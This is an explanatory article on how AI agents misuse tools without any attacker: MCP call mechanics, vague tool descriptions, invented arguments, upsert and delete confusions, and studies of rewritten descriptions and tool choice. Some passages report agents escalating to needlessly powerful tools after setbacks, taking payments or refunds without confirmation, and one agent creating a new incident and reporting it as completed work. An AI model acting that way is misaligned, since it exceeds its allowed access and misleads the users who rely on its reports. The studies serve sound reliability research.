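# Tool misuse by AI agents: ambiguous tool descriptions, hallucinated signatures and irreversible side effects

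## How agents call tools and where a call can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as one that looks up a customer or sends an email. Agents edit code, answer support requests and keep business records. They sometimes call the wrong tool, fill in a value that nobody gave them, change the wrong record, or send the same message twice. Tool misuse here means errors like these, made while the agent is trying to do what its user asked and no attacker has interfered. Security researchers also use the phrase for attacks in which someone plants instructions to turn an agent against its user, and those need different defences.

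On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a request for a tool, but another program, the harness, has to run the tool. The harness also shows the model which tools are available and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for practitioners, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that shape the model's behaviour and "harness" for the loop that runs it, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which covers both the model and the harness. This definition is useful for studying errors because the model may write a wrong call and the harness may run a correct one twice.

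Developers used to write a separate connection for each service a model used. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to replace these. A service runs an MCP server that offers tools, and any harness with an MCP client can connect to the server and use them. The MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it issued the current revision on 28 July 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January. A shared standard can contribute to errors because the people who write a tool's description often cannot know which model will read it or which other tools that model will have.

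### One call, step by step

Take a small office agent with five tools, which reach a company's customer records and its mail.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | a name or email address | returns the matching records and changes nothing |
| `update_customer` | a customer ID and new values | changes an existing record |
| `upsert_customer` | an email address and values | updates the record with that email address or, if there is none, creates one |
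| `create_draft` | recipient, subject, text | saves an unsent message |
| `send_email` | recipient, subject, text | sends a message at once |

An "upsert", a blend of "update" and "insert", is a common database operation that updates the record with a matching key, or inserts a new record if none matches. Here the key is the email address.

A user types: "Maria Keller has moved to 12 Mill Lane, Leeds. Update her record and write to her to confirm." Before the model can do anything about this, the harness needs the list of tools, so it sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool. In the format of the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the definition of `update_customer` could look like this:

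```json
{
  "name": "update_customer",
  "description": "Change fields of an existing customer record.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier returned by find_customer"
      },
      "email": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "New email address"
      },
      "address": {
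        "type": "string",
        "description": "New postal address"
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema, under `inputSchema`, is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, their types and which ones the caller must supply. Here only `customer_id` is required, and the schema's last line forbids unlisted parameters. The tool's name, parameters and parameter types make up its signature. A definition may also include annotations, which declare properties such as "read-only" or "destructive" that the harness may use.

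The harness then passes the definitions to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* says that the company's models receive them inside the system message, the block of standing instructions for the conversation, in a syntax the models were trained on. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* points out, the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and, after a call, the result. (Anthropic has trained its models on the exact signatures of a few common tools, such as those for running shell commands and editing files, and the models call these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.) If the code behind `update_customer` does something that its definition leaves out, the model has to guess it. Researchers call recurring defects in tool descriptions "description smells".

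With the user's request and the definitions in its context, the model generates its output, which may contain no tool call, one, or several. The office agent would first call `find_customer` with the name "Maria Keller" and get back a record with the identifier C-1187. Its next output names `update_customer` and gives two arguments, and the harness wraps these in a request to the server:

```json
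{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_customer",
    "arguments": {
      "customer_id": "C-1187",
      "address": "12 Mill Lane, Leeds"
    }
  }
}
```

A live request also carries the protocol version and some client details, but the model wrote only the tool's name and the arguments. The identifier needs care because MCP now has no sessions, so nothing in the protocol ties this update to the earlier search. The model copies C-1187 from the search result into the update call, and the server acts on whichever identifier it receives.

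Before sending the request, the harness can check it against the schema and show it to a person. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but does not require this. MCP tools are "model-controlled" by design, so the model can find and call them without waiting for anyone.

The server runs the function and returns a result, such as the text "Updated C-1187" with the flag `isError` set to false. It reports failures in two ways. If the call is malformed or names an unknown tool, the server returns a protocol error, which models are less likely to be able to fix. If the call is well formed but the tool fails, for example because a date has the wrong format or a value is out of range, the server sets `isError` to true and describes the problem. The harness should pass that description to the model so that it can correct the call. A well-formed call that names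 the wrong customer may produce neither error, because the server has no way to check which Maria Keller the user meant.

The result enters the model's context, and the loop repeats until the model writes an answer without calling another tool. That answer is weak evidence of what happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells its user it has booked a flight, but confirming this requires checking the database for a reservation.

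### Why a wrong action outlasts a wrong answer

If a chatbot gets a customer's address wrong in a reply, the user can notice the mistake and ignore it. If an agent writes the wrong address to the customer database, the error remains after the conversation ends, and the next invoice goes to that address. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes failures in conversation, which are typically informational, from an agent's failures, which are operational. This distinction is perhaps a little too sharp, since people do act on bad advice. But bad advice does damage only if a person acts on it, while a tool call can do damage without any further human action.

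A side effect is a change that a call makes outside the conversation, such as sending an email, deleting a file or editing a record. It is irreversible if the agent and its user cannot restore the earlier state with the means they have. For example, an update to Maria's address is reversible if `find_customer` returned her old address along with her identifier, because the agent still has the old address in its context and can write it back. If the call did not return the old address and the database keeps no history, the same update is irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible once it reaches Maria's inbox, whatever the agent has in its context.

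The only remaining option in such a case is compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. A shop that has charged a customer twice can refund one charge. The office agent can send Maria a correction, but she will already have read the first message.

Mistakes made early in a task can also become harder to repair as the task continues. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that later steps build on the agent's unchecked assumptions, so the damage from one wrong action includes everything that follows from it. Suppose the agent accidentally creates a second record for Maria and then quotes its new customer number in the confirmation. Deleting the duplicate is no longer enough, because the number Maria received would no longer match any record.

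### Six places where a call can fail

An agent can make a valid call to a real tool and still have picked the wrong one. `upsert_customer` resembles `update_customer`, but it creates a duplicate customer record if the email address in the call differs from the one on file. "Write to her to confirm" could mean `create_draft` or `send_email`, and only the draft gives the user a chance to read the message before it is sent.

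A model can invent a signature or a value. It may call `edit_customer`, a tool the server doesn't offer, or pass `postal_address`, a parameter the schema doesn't have. It may also add a postcode that the user never gave, because British addresses usually have one. A hallucinated argument is a parameter or value that the model supplies without support in the schema, the request or earlier results. A harness that checks calls against the schema will catch `postal_address` but not the postcode, since any string satisfies the schema.

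A call can act on the wrong record. The company may have two customers named Maria Keller, or the model may write C-1178 instead of C-1187. Even if the tool, the parameter names and the new address are all correct, the call then changes the wrong customer's address, and that customer's invoices go to Mill Lane.

An agent can make exactly the call it intended and still cause an unintended effect, because of a default or setting it does not see. Suppose the customer system automatically sends a notice whenever an address changes. The `update_customer` call then triggers a notice to Maria, and the agent's own confirmation is the second message she gets.

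Retrying a call can also repeat its effect. Suppose the agent calls `send_email`, the message goes out, and the connection drops before the result comes back. The harness treats the missing result as a failure and retries the call, which can send the email again. Repeating `update_customer` with the same address would do no harm if it only sets the field, because that operation is idempotent, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. For operations that are not idempotent, such as sending an email, some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request.

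The remaining failure is that the agent does not stop before an irreversible step when it has reason to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian name three reasons to stop: a required input is missing, the agent cannot confirm something it relies on, or nobody has authorised a step with serious consequences. They illustrate missing input with a request to "give Sarah a bonus", which leaves open which Sarah, how much and why. Failure to stop often occurs together with another mistake. For example, an agent that finds two Maria Kellers and emails one without asking has failed to stop, and may also have picked the wrong record. It is still worth treating failure to stop separately from the other mistake, because a pause gives the user a chance to catch a bad call whatever is wrong with it. Failure to stop is also hard to reconstruct afterwards, because an agent that goes ahead typically leaves no log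 of what it did not know.

### The seven error types of ToolScan

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier classification of seven error types. It draws its cases from fields such as films, patents and travel, and compares the models' calls with correct sequences annotated by people. "API" in the names of the types stands for application programming interface, the means by which one program calls another.

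| ToolScan type | What the model does | Nearest of the six failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect function name | invents a function that is not on the list | invented signature |
| Incorrect argument name | invents a parameter, such as `releasestart` for `startyear` | invented signature |
| Incorrect argument type | writes the text "True" where the function takes the logical value True | invented signature |
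| Incorrect argument value | asks for workplace jokes when the user wanted food jokes, or omits a required argument | invented value; wrong record, if the value is an identifier |
| Repeated API calls | makes exactly the same call again | repeated effect |
| Insufficient API calls | fetches a film's details but not where to stream it | wrong tool, in part |
| Invalid format | writes output in an inappropriate format | none, if no call reaches a tool |

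Some of these failures do not fit neatly into ToolScan's error types. ToolScan has no separate type for choosing an existing tool that is wrong for the task. "Incorrect function name" covers only names that do not exist, and Kokane and colleagues discuss the confusion of similar functions under insufficient calls, presumably because the call that the task needed is missing. "Repeated API calls" covers identical calls that the model writes, but not a second email that the harness sends on its own. A repeated film search also counts the same as a repeated payment would, although repeating the payment would do more harm.

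Other classifications include further kinds of failure. *ToolFailBench* (Soni) has categories for an agent that skips a tool it needs, ignores a result, fabricates output, or calls a tool unnecessarily. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) compares 27 papers on agent failures, and lists ToolScan alongside a scheme for web services that also counts misreading a tool's output. It adds that leading models have become comparatively good at picking a function for a single request, but have more trouble when a task runs over many turns.

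ToolScan has no counterpart for two of the six failures, the unforeseen effect and the failure to stop. This is largely because it illustrates its error types with lookups. A film search that runs too early, or does slightly more than the model predicted, leaves nothing to repair. But a call to `send_email` can do damage even when it matches the schema in every detail.

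## What tool descriptions leave out

The office agent has to choose between `update_customer` and `upsert_customer` using their names, their schemas and perhaps a sentence describing each. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, argue that such a sentence is a specification, which sets out what the tool does and what input it needs, so that a programmer could check the code against it. They argue that it is also a prompt, because its wording affects which tool the model picks and what arguments it writes.

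A description can fail as a specification or as a prompt. If `update_customer` were wrongly described as keeping old addresses, an agent that relied on the description might overwrite the only copy of an address. "Saves customer details" would be true of both tools, but it is nearly useless as a prompt because it gives the model no reason to choose one over the other.

Software can check tool descriptions only in part. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) covers 2,766 tools on 195 servers and reports no fatal schema errors. All but seven of the tools had a description, but judging whether those descriptions were useful requires some idea of what a good one contains.

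### Six components of a description

Hasan and colleagues started with Anthropic's guidance for tool developers and had an AI research agent collect 15 more sources, including tutorials, blog posts, Reddit threads and research papers. Two of the researchers read these independently and identified six components of a tool description. Nine of the 15 sources mention a tool's purpose, but only two mention its limitations. The team then wrote a guide for scoring each component from one to five, with an average below three counting as a smell.

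| Component | Smell if missing or poor | Share of tools with the smell | What it could be for `upsert_customer` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unclear Purpose | 56.0% | "Updates the customer with this email address, or creates a new customer if none matches." |
| Guidelines | Missing Usage Guidelines | 89.3% | "Use for imports. To change a customer you have already found, use `update_customer`." |
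| Limitations | Unstated Limitations | 89.8% | "Matches on email address only, never on name." |
| Parameter explanation | Opaque Parameters | 84.3% | "`email`: the address now on file, not a new one." |
| Examples | Exemplar Issues | 77.9% | a sample call with its result |
| Length and completeness | Underspecified or Incomplete | 79.1% | at least three or four sentences in all |

A description with all six components could get full marks and still omit an effect. Suppose the customer system emails a welcome message to everyone it adds. The scoring guide has no item for side effects, and its limitations entry covers what the tool does not return, its scope and its constraints. A grader might count the welcome message as part of the tool's "behavior", which the purpose entry mentions, but the guide has no instruction to look for it.

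### How common the smells are

Hasan and colleagues applied the guide to 856 tools on 103 MCP servers taken from four earlier papers. Official organisations such as GitHub and PayPal maintain 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. The researchers found at least one smell in 97.1% of the descriptions, and no significant difference in quality between official and community servers. PayPal's full description of its `create_invoice` tool is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." An agent cannot tell from this whether the call also sends the invoice to a customer.

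The scanner that produced these figures consists of three language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). Each model scored every description independently, and the researchers averaged the results. Agreement between the models, measured by a statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.62 for examples to 0.90 for parameter explanations. Nobody compared the scores with human judgements. The researchers defend this by arguing that it is models that read tool descriptions, which is reasonable up to a point. But three models can share a bias towards long descriptions, and their agreement is not evidence that low-scoring descriptions lead to wrong calls.

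The guide is also strict, which inflates the headline figure. A description of one or two brief sentences gets at most two points for length, however clear it is. Parameters explained only in the schema get one point, although the model also receives the schema. The definition of `update_customer` shown earlier has a one-sentence description and explains its parameters in the schema, so it has at least two smells under the guide. Oddly, 77.9% of tools fail the entry on examples, which penalises descriptions that use examples in place of prose but does not require any examples. The models also agreed least on this entry. The 56% of tools with an unclear purpose are harder to attribute to strictness, because a description needs only a basic explanation of what the tool does to get three points for purpose.

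### How a vague date became years of data

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problems a poor description can cause with a scenario built on a real MCP server for Yahoo Finance. A team connects a finance assistant to the server, which offers a tool called `get_historical_stock_prices`. The assistant handles simple requests well, such as one for the last month of prices. But when users start asking about particular times, such as what happened around last March, it becomes slow and expensive. The logs show that the model repeatedly requests several years of prices.

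The tool's description includes the instruction "Either use period parameter or use start and end", but it doesn't give the exact names of the start and end parameters or a date format. The model doesn't know how to write a date range that the tool will accept, so it uses `period` instead, with a value long enough to include March. The team switches to a modified copy of the server whose description names `start_date` and `end_date` and specifies the format yyyy-mm-dd, and the model then requests only the weeks it needs.

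The model's choice was sensible given the information it had, and because the tool only looked things up, the choice wasted only time and money. If a tool for deleting old invoices had the same description, the same choice would delete several years of invoices.

### What rewriting the descriptions changed

Hasan and colleagues measured the effect of better descriptions by using GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite those in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks in six domains, including financial analysis and web search. A model cannot know a tool's limits without using it, so the researchers also ran the tools on tasks that should succeed and tasks that should fail, and GPT-4.1-mini used the logs to write the final descriptions. The descriptions' median quality scores rose from between one and two points to nearly five, but this is weak evidence of quality because GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the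 three graders.

The success rates of the agents are better evidence.

| Model | Tasks solved, original descriptions | Tasks solved, rewritten descriptions | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

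The median gain across the four models was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Of the 24 model-domain combinations, 13 improved and four (16.67%) got worse, while the rest did not change or failed to run. The largest gain was 32.5 points, for Qwen3-Coder in finance, and the largest loss was 9.09 points, for GLM-4.5 in web search.

The comparison is only partly controlled. For GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, the researchers ran only the rewritten descriptions and took the results for the original ones from the paper that introduced MCP-Universe. They also used a different search server for the web tasks. Qwen3-Next is the only model they ran with both versions, and its rewrite left out examples and parameter explanations because its context window is smaller. With the rewrite, its success rate rose by 5.63 percentage points and it needed fewer steps. The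 gain in success therefore has some support from a direct comparison, but the increase in steps comes entirely from the models whose baselines were taken from the earlier paper.

If the increase is real, an agent that can send messages and change records may do so in some of its extra steps. Hasan and colleagues count steps without separating reads from writes.

A more recent test suggests that descriptions are only part of the problem. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent study records of past runs and then edit the tools of a simulated customer-service agent. They ran each held-out task 30 times with the old tools and 30 times with the new ones, to separate real changes from chance. When the coding agent could edit both descriptions and code, success in the telecom domain rose by 7.25 points, the only significant gain in the experiment. A version that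 could edit only descriptions did substantially worse in the airline and telecom domains, although it also started with less information about the past runs. A simplified version of DRAFT, an earlier rewriting method, significantly lowered the telecom results. The new tools often made the agent more expensive to run, partly because their text was longer.

Editing the code helps because the model also reads what a tool returns. One telecom tool returned a customer's data usage and plan limit, so the agent had to work out whether any data remained. The edited version also returns the remaining amount. Editing descriptions alone can still help. Ravichandran and colleagues did this on three of Netflix's production servers. Agents passed more tasks on one server, and on the other two they did their tasks as well as before, with fewer tool errors and at lower cost.

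### Why a fuller description can do worse

Hasan and colleagues also tested which components matter by removing parts of the rewritten descriptions in five combinations of a model and a domain, covering 192 tasks in all. No set of components was best in every combination. GPT-4.1 solved 57.5% of the finance tasks with the full descriptions and 67.5% with only purpose and guidelines. In location tasks, it did best with the full descriptions, at 31%, and fell to 20% with only purpose and guidelines.

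The finance result has a fairly clear explanation in how the descriptions were rewritten. An automatic rewrite that fills in every component will do so even where there is nothing useful to add, and the model that later reads the description can't distinguish the useful sentences from the rest. GPT-4.1-mini wrote new guidelines and limitations for `get_historical_stock_prices`. The guidelines included a useful instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, because of how the tool returns closing prices. The limitations included the remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which gives a model nothing to act on and may make it less likely to follow the surrounding instructions.

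Length is a cost in itself, since every added sentence usually takes up context in every task, including tasks that never use the tool.

When the researchers removed examples from the tool descriptions and kept everything else, they found no statistically significant loss in any of the five combinations. Success fell in three combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The largest fall, from 18.18% to 12.73% in web search, amounts to three tasks out of 55. With so few tasks, a test could easily miss a modest benefit, so the result doesn't show that examples have no effect. A developer who needs to save space could reasonably start by cutting the examples, but should check the effect on the agent's own tasks.

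### Comparing the description with the code

A scanner that reads only tool descriptions can detect vague ones, but it can't detect a clear description that is false. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of defect in *From Docs to Descriptions*. They collected 10,831 MCP servers from public sources, extracted the tools' descriptions and the code behind them, and had GPT-4o-mini list the mismatches. They sorted these into 18 smells under four headings. Their sample is far larger than Hasan and colleagues', but they relied on a single small model for the labels and report no human check of them.

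They also tested whether the defects affect which tool a model selects. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one respect. They then gave GPT-4o-mini 100 requests per type, ranging from "Read file" to requests with a full path and a reason.

| Heading | Common smells, with number of cases | Selection rate, poor description | Selection rate, good description |
|---|---|---|---|
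| Functionality | repeated tool names (7,894); confusing account of what the tool does (3,572); no account of when to use it (2,972) | 6.2% | 17.8% |
| Accuracy | wrong meaning for a parameter (3,449); unclear boundaries (1,137); undeclared behaviour (931) | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| Completeness | no account of return values (3,093); unexplained parameters (1,285); missing side effects (773) | 8.4% | 14.3% |
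| Conciseness | irrelevant details (2,904); too many technical terms (467) | 9.1% | 10.6% |

Clearly stating what a tool does and when to use it helped most, especially for very short requests. This fits the finance result above, where purpose and guidelines were enough. The two teams disagree about length. Hasan and colleagues count a short description as a defect, while Wang and colleagues count a cluttered one. The small effect of conciseness in the table suggests that clutter has little effect on tool selection, at least for this model. The experiment could not measure the effect of repeated tool names, the most common smell, because the researchers replaced all names with random identifiers.

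In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini chose among five servers that did the same job. The researchers had improved the description of one, and the model selected it 72% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance. This is evidence of how strongly a description works as a prompt, but not of a gain in correctness, since any of the five would have done the job. A description that exaggerated what its tool can do might attract calls just as well.

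### Whether stating side effects changes behaviour

These results measure task success, which is whether the agent reached the goal, and selection rates, which show which tool it picked, but not irreversible harm. An agent that books the wrong flight, cancels it and then books the right one may pass the task, and neither measure includes the cancellation fee. Better descriptions could raise task success without changing the number of unwanted emails or deletions, or could even increase that number if they make an agent more likely to act.

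Tool descriptions often omit side effects, although it is hard to measure how often. Wang and colleagues found 773 cases across 10,831 servers, but the share among tools that change something must be higher than these figures suggest, because many tools only read data and have no side effects to mention. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies the descriptions of 1,856 tools and finds that 65.19% give only the basic function and 7.00% include information relevant to security. Annotations could supply the missing information, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 70% of destructive MCP tools (plausible range 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server.

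*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports that agents took fewer duplicate and unsafe actions when the tool interface made external effects explicit. The experiment changed the interface but kept the task, the model and the system behind the tools the same. Its rationale is that a model cannot make up for missing information by reasoning. If `upsert_customer` returns "Saved" whether it updates a record or creates one, the agent cannot tell when it has created a duplicate. The result supports telling agents about effects, but an interface includes more than descriptions, so the experiment does not show whether a sentence in the description would be enough.

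In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated office tasks such as sending email and cancelling meetings, and tested it in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. They varied whether the tool descriptions, in training and in the test, marked which tools were destructive. The instructions always told the model to ask before any irreversible action. Without the marks, the trained model made 24 payments, cancellations or refunds without confirmation in 547 tasks. With them it made 19, a difference that could be chance. The share of purchases it made only after the user had confirmed rose from 32% to 50%.

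The experiment does not isolate the effect of the descriptions, because the researchers also renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated training examples to keep the model from associating asking with particular names. Before any of this training, Qwen3-4B had made only seven unconfirmed calls in the shop. The training taught it to finish office tasks quickly and made it less likely to ask about unfamiliar tools, and the marked descriptions only partly reversed that decline.

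## Choosing between similar operations

An agent choosing between two similar tools can call the wrong one even when it has a clear description of each. Such tools often behave identically in ordinary cases and differ only in a case the agent doesn't expect, such as a key that matches no record.

### Create, update, upsert and replace

A create operation adds a new record. An update changes the fields named in the call, leaves the others alone, and fails if it cannot find the record. An upsert updates the record that matches its key, or creates one if there is no match. A replace overwrites the whole record with the contents of the call, so any field the call omits becomes blank or returns to its default. Web services often use the HTTP method PATCH for partial changes and PUT for replacements, but not all follow this convention. Tool names are no more reliable, since a tool called `save_customer`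 could do any of the four.

Before the office agent acts, the customer system holds one record for Maria Keller, C-1187, with her name, email address, telephone number and old address in York. Suppose that every operation identifies a customer by email address, and that the agent supplies only her email address and new postal address.

| Operation | Email address in the call | Records afterwards | Result |
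|---|---|---|---|
| update | `maria.keller@example.com` | C-1187 has the Leeds address and is otherwise unchanged | "Updated C-1187" |
| update | `maria.keler@example.com` | C-1187 is unchanged | error: no such customer |
| upsert | `maria.keler@example.com` | C-1187 still has the York address; a new record, C-1203, has the Leeds address and the misspelt email | "Saved" |
| replace | `maria.keller@example.com` | C-1187 has the Leeds address but no name or telephone number | "Saved" |
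| create | `maria.keller@example.com` | C-1187 still has the York address; C-1203 has the Leeds address | "Created C-1203" |

After the failed update, the agent needs only one more call. The upsert with the same typing error appears to succeed, and Maria's next invoice goes to York. A rule against duplicate email addresses would stop the create but not the upsert, because the misspelt address is new to the system. The office agent's own `update_customer` takes a customer ID, and a typing error in that also fails visibly unless it produces another customer's ID. Upserts remain useful for imports and for writes that a program may need to repeat safely.

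The replacement is harder to notice because the field the agent meant to change is correct. If the agent never read the phone number and the system keeps no history, the number cannot be recovered. A schema that required every field would reject the incomplete call, though the model might then invent a phone number to satisfy it.

### Draft or send

The office agent's two mail tools take the same arguments. This call saves a message for the user to read:

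```json
{
  "name": "create_draft",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "maria.keller@example.com",
    "subject": "Your new address",
    "text": "We have changed your address to 12 Mill Lane, Leeds."
  }
}
```

This one sends it to Maria at once:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "maria.keller@example.com",
    "subject": "Your new address",
    "text": "We have changed your address to 12 Mill Lane, Leeds."
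  }
}
```

A schema check compares the arguments with the schema of the tool the model called, so a call to draft the message and a call to send it both pass. Catching the wrong choice would require knowing whether the user wanted to see the message first, and the instruction "write to her to confirm" doesn't specify that. Some developers therefore let an agent write drafts but have a person send them.

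### Archive, trash or delete

A user who asks an agent to "clear out" old messages might want them archived, moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Archiving takes a message out of the inbox but keeps it in the mailbox; in Gmail, a program does this by removing the message's inbox label. Moving a message to the trash marks it for later deletion. According to Nylas, a company that sells email software, trashed Gmail messages stay recoverable for 30 days. Permanent deletion skips that period. Google's reference page, *Method: users.messages.delete*, carries this warning: "This operation cannot be undone. Prefer messages.trash instead."

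| Gmail method | What the caller identifies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `messages.trash` | one message | moves it to the trash |
| `threads.trash` | one conversation | moves the conversation and all its messages to the trash |
| `messages.delete` | one message | deletes it permanently |
| `messages.batchDelete` | up to 1,000 messages | deletes them all permanently |

The trash and delete methods for single messages take the same two parameters, a user and a message ID, and both require an empty request body. A successful trash call returns the message, as Google's *Method: users.messages.trash* shows, while a successful delete returns an empty object. An agent learns even less from the batch method, which does not guarantee that the messages existed, according to Google's *gmail v1.users.messages*. Google's *Method: users.threads.trash* specifies that the thread method moves every message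 in the conversation to the trash, which may be more than an agent intends.

Gmail's permission check can distinguish permanent deletion from moving mail to the trash. Permanent deletion requires full mailbox access, while the trash methods also accept a narrower permission. If the developer grants only the narrower one, Gmail rejects a delete call even though it would pass any schema check.

### Creating a record after an update fails

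When an update visibly fails, the data is safe only if the agent responds sensibly. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes agents that failed to update a record and then created a new one. The paper's benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments, each with its own tools and permissions, that have to pass work to one another. Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing business records and 100 involve approving or refusing requests under company policy. To score the record-changing tasks, the benchmark starts from fresh databases and compares them before and after each task, and three language models judge by majority vote whether each agent did its part. The best of the 12 models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 59% of these tasks.

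In one task, an agent had to update an existing IT incident, INC_051, by marking it as in progress, assigning it to someone and adding a note. The agent searched with `find_incident_by_number`, which expects an incident's number, but supplied its ID. When the search found nothing, the agent concluded that the incident did not exist, created INC_101 and made the changes there. Other agents then updated a staff case, sent an email and booked a meeting based on the new incident. The closing summary listed "INC_101 (originally requested as INC_051)" among the finished work, but INC_051 was never updated.

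Yu and colleagues report the same substitution for two other incidents and for knowledge-base articles, and call it a recurring failure across several models. They do not count the cases, so it is unclear how common the failure is.

The user had explicitly asked for an update, so the agent did not misunderstand the request. It treated "no incident has this number" as "this incident does not exist", and a search result that explained the difference might have prevented the error. The update and create tools were separate, but the agent combined them into the equivalent of an upsert, so developers cannot prevent this behaviour just by removing upsert tools.

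Failed calls can also push agents towards more powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests 11 models on tasks for which a less powerful tool is enough. Six used a needlessly powerful tool at rates above 30%, including Qwen3-8B at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. After setbacks, many agents moved quickly to broader tools. The paper attributes this to agents losing confidence in the weaker tools, though the calls alone cannot establish that. Other agents abandon a task after a temporary error when they could have tried again, according to *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with many tools.

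### Two explanations for wrong choices

A common explanation for wrong choices is that the model has poor information about its tools or too many to choose from. The gains from rewriting descriptions support this explanation, as does *ComplexMCP*, in which success fell for several models as irrelevant tools were added. In *AgentFlux*, Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 50 file-management tasks and scored it by the share of expected tool outputs it produced. Its score fell from 16% to 10.4% when they added tools from two other applications, raising the total from 12 to 30.

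When a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, chose the tools and the small model wrote the arguments, the score rose from 16% to 60.8%. With the roles reversed, it reached only 28.8%, so choosing tools was the small model's main weakness. Naming the tools and arguments in the task raised the score only to 22%, so unclear requests were probably not the main reason for the low score.

Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, suggests instead that the model locates the right tool but fails to choose it. As a language model generates text, it gives different weights, known as attention, to different parts of what it has already read. Chen measured how much attention three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave to each tool definition in 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling. The models chose wrongly 198 times. The correct tool received the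 most attention in 80% of these failures, compared with 21% expected by chance, and received less attention than the chosen tool in only 10%.

Chen then tried to repair the failures, either by changing the prompt or by intervening inside the model.

| Repair | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| list the correct tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| list the correct tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |
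| raise the output score of the correct name | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| push the model's internal state towards the correct tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |
| raise attention to the correct tool's definition | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| raise attention to the definition, except the tool's name | 43.9% | 38.7% |

These figures are for the three models combined. Chen reports that the best prompt repair achieved 23%. In separate synthetic tests, changing attention also shifted the choices of ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

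The contrast between internal and prompt repairs is less decisive than it looks. Every repair in the table relies on knowing the correct answer, and the internal ones push the model directly towards it, so their advantage over moving a definition up the list is unsurprising. Neither prompt repair involved improving a tool description. The prompts also contained only about five tools, so the main result provides little evidence about overcrowding. In Chen's synthetic tests with longer lists, Qwen2.5-3B's success rate fell from 55% to 37% as the list grew, which suggests that crowding matters as well.

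The failures arose in an artificial setting, where Chen scored each candidate name and took the highest-scoring one instead of letting the models write calls freely. When the same models wrote freely, they named the correct function about 93% of the time. Chen also built a selector that uses attention to choose a tool without knowing the correct answer. It raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% in the artificial setting. But when Chen gave the selector's choice as a hint to models writing freely, the share of fully correct calls rose by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. In a test with several steps, the selector made choices worse.

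The two explanations may describe different parts of the same failure. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal state over a few example requests for each tool, then measured how close the state for a new request was to each average. Calls were more likely to be wrong when a request was about equally close to two tools. For the three models they tested on BFCL, this signal ranked a wrong call as riskier than a correct one 74% to 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Vague descriptions and near-duplicate tools could plausibly make these near-ties more common, and a weakness in how the model makes its final choice would then lead it to pick the wrong tool in some of them.

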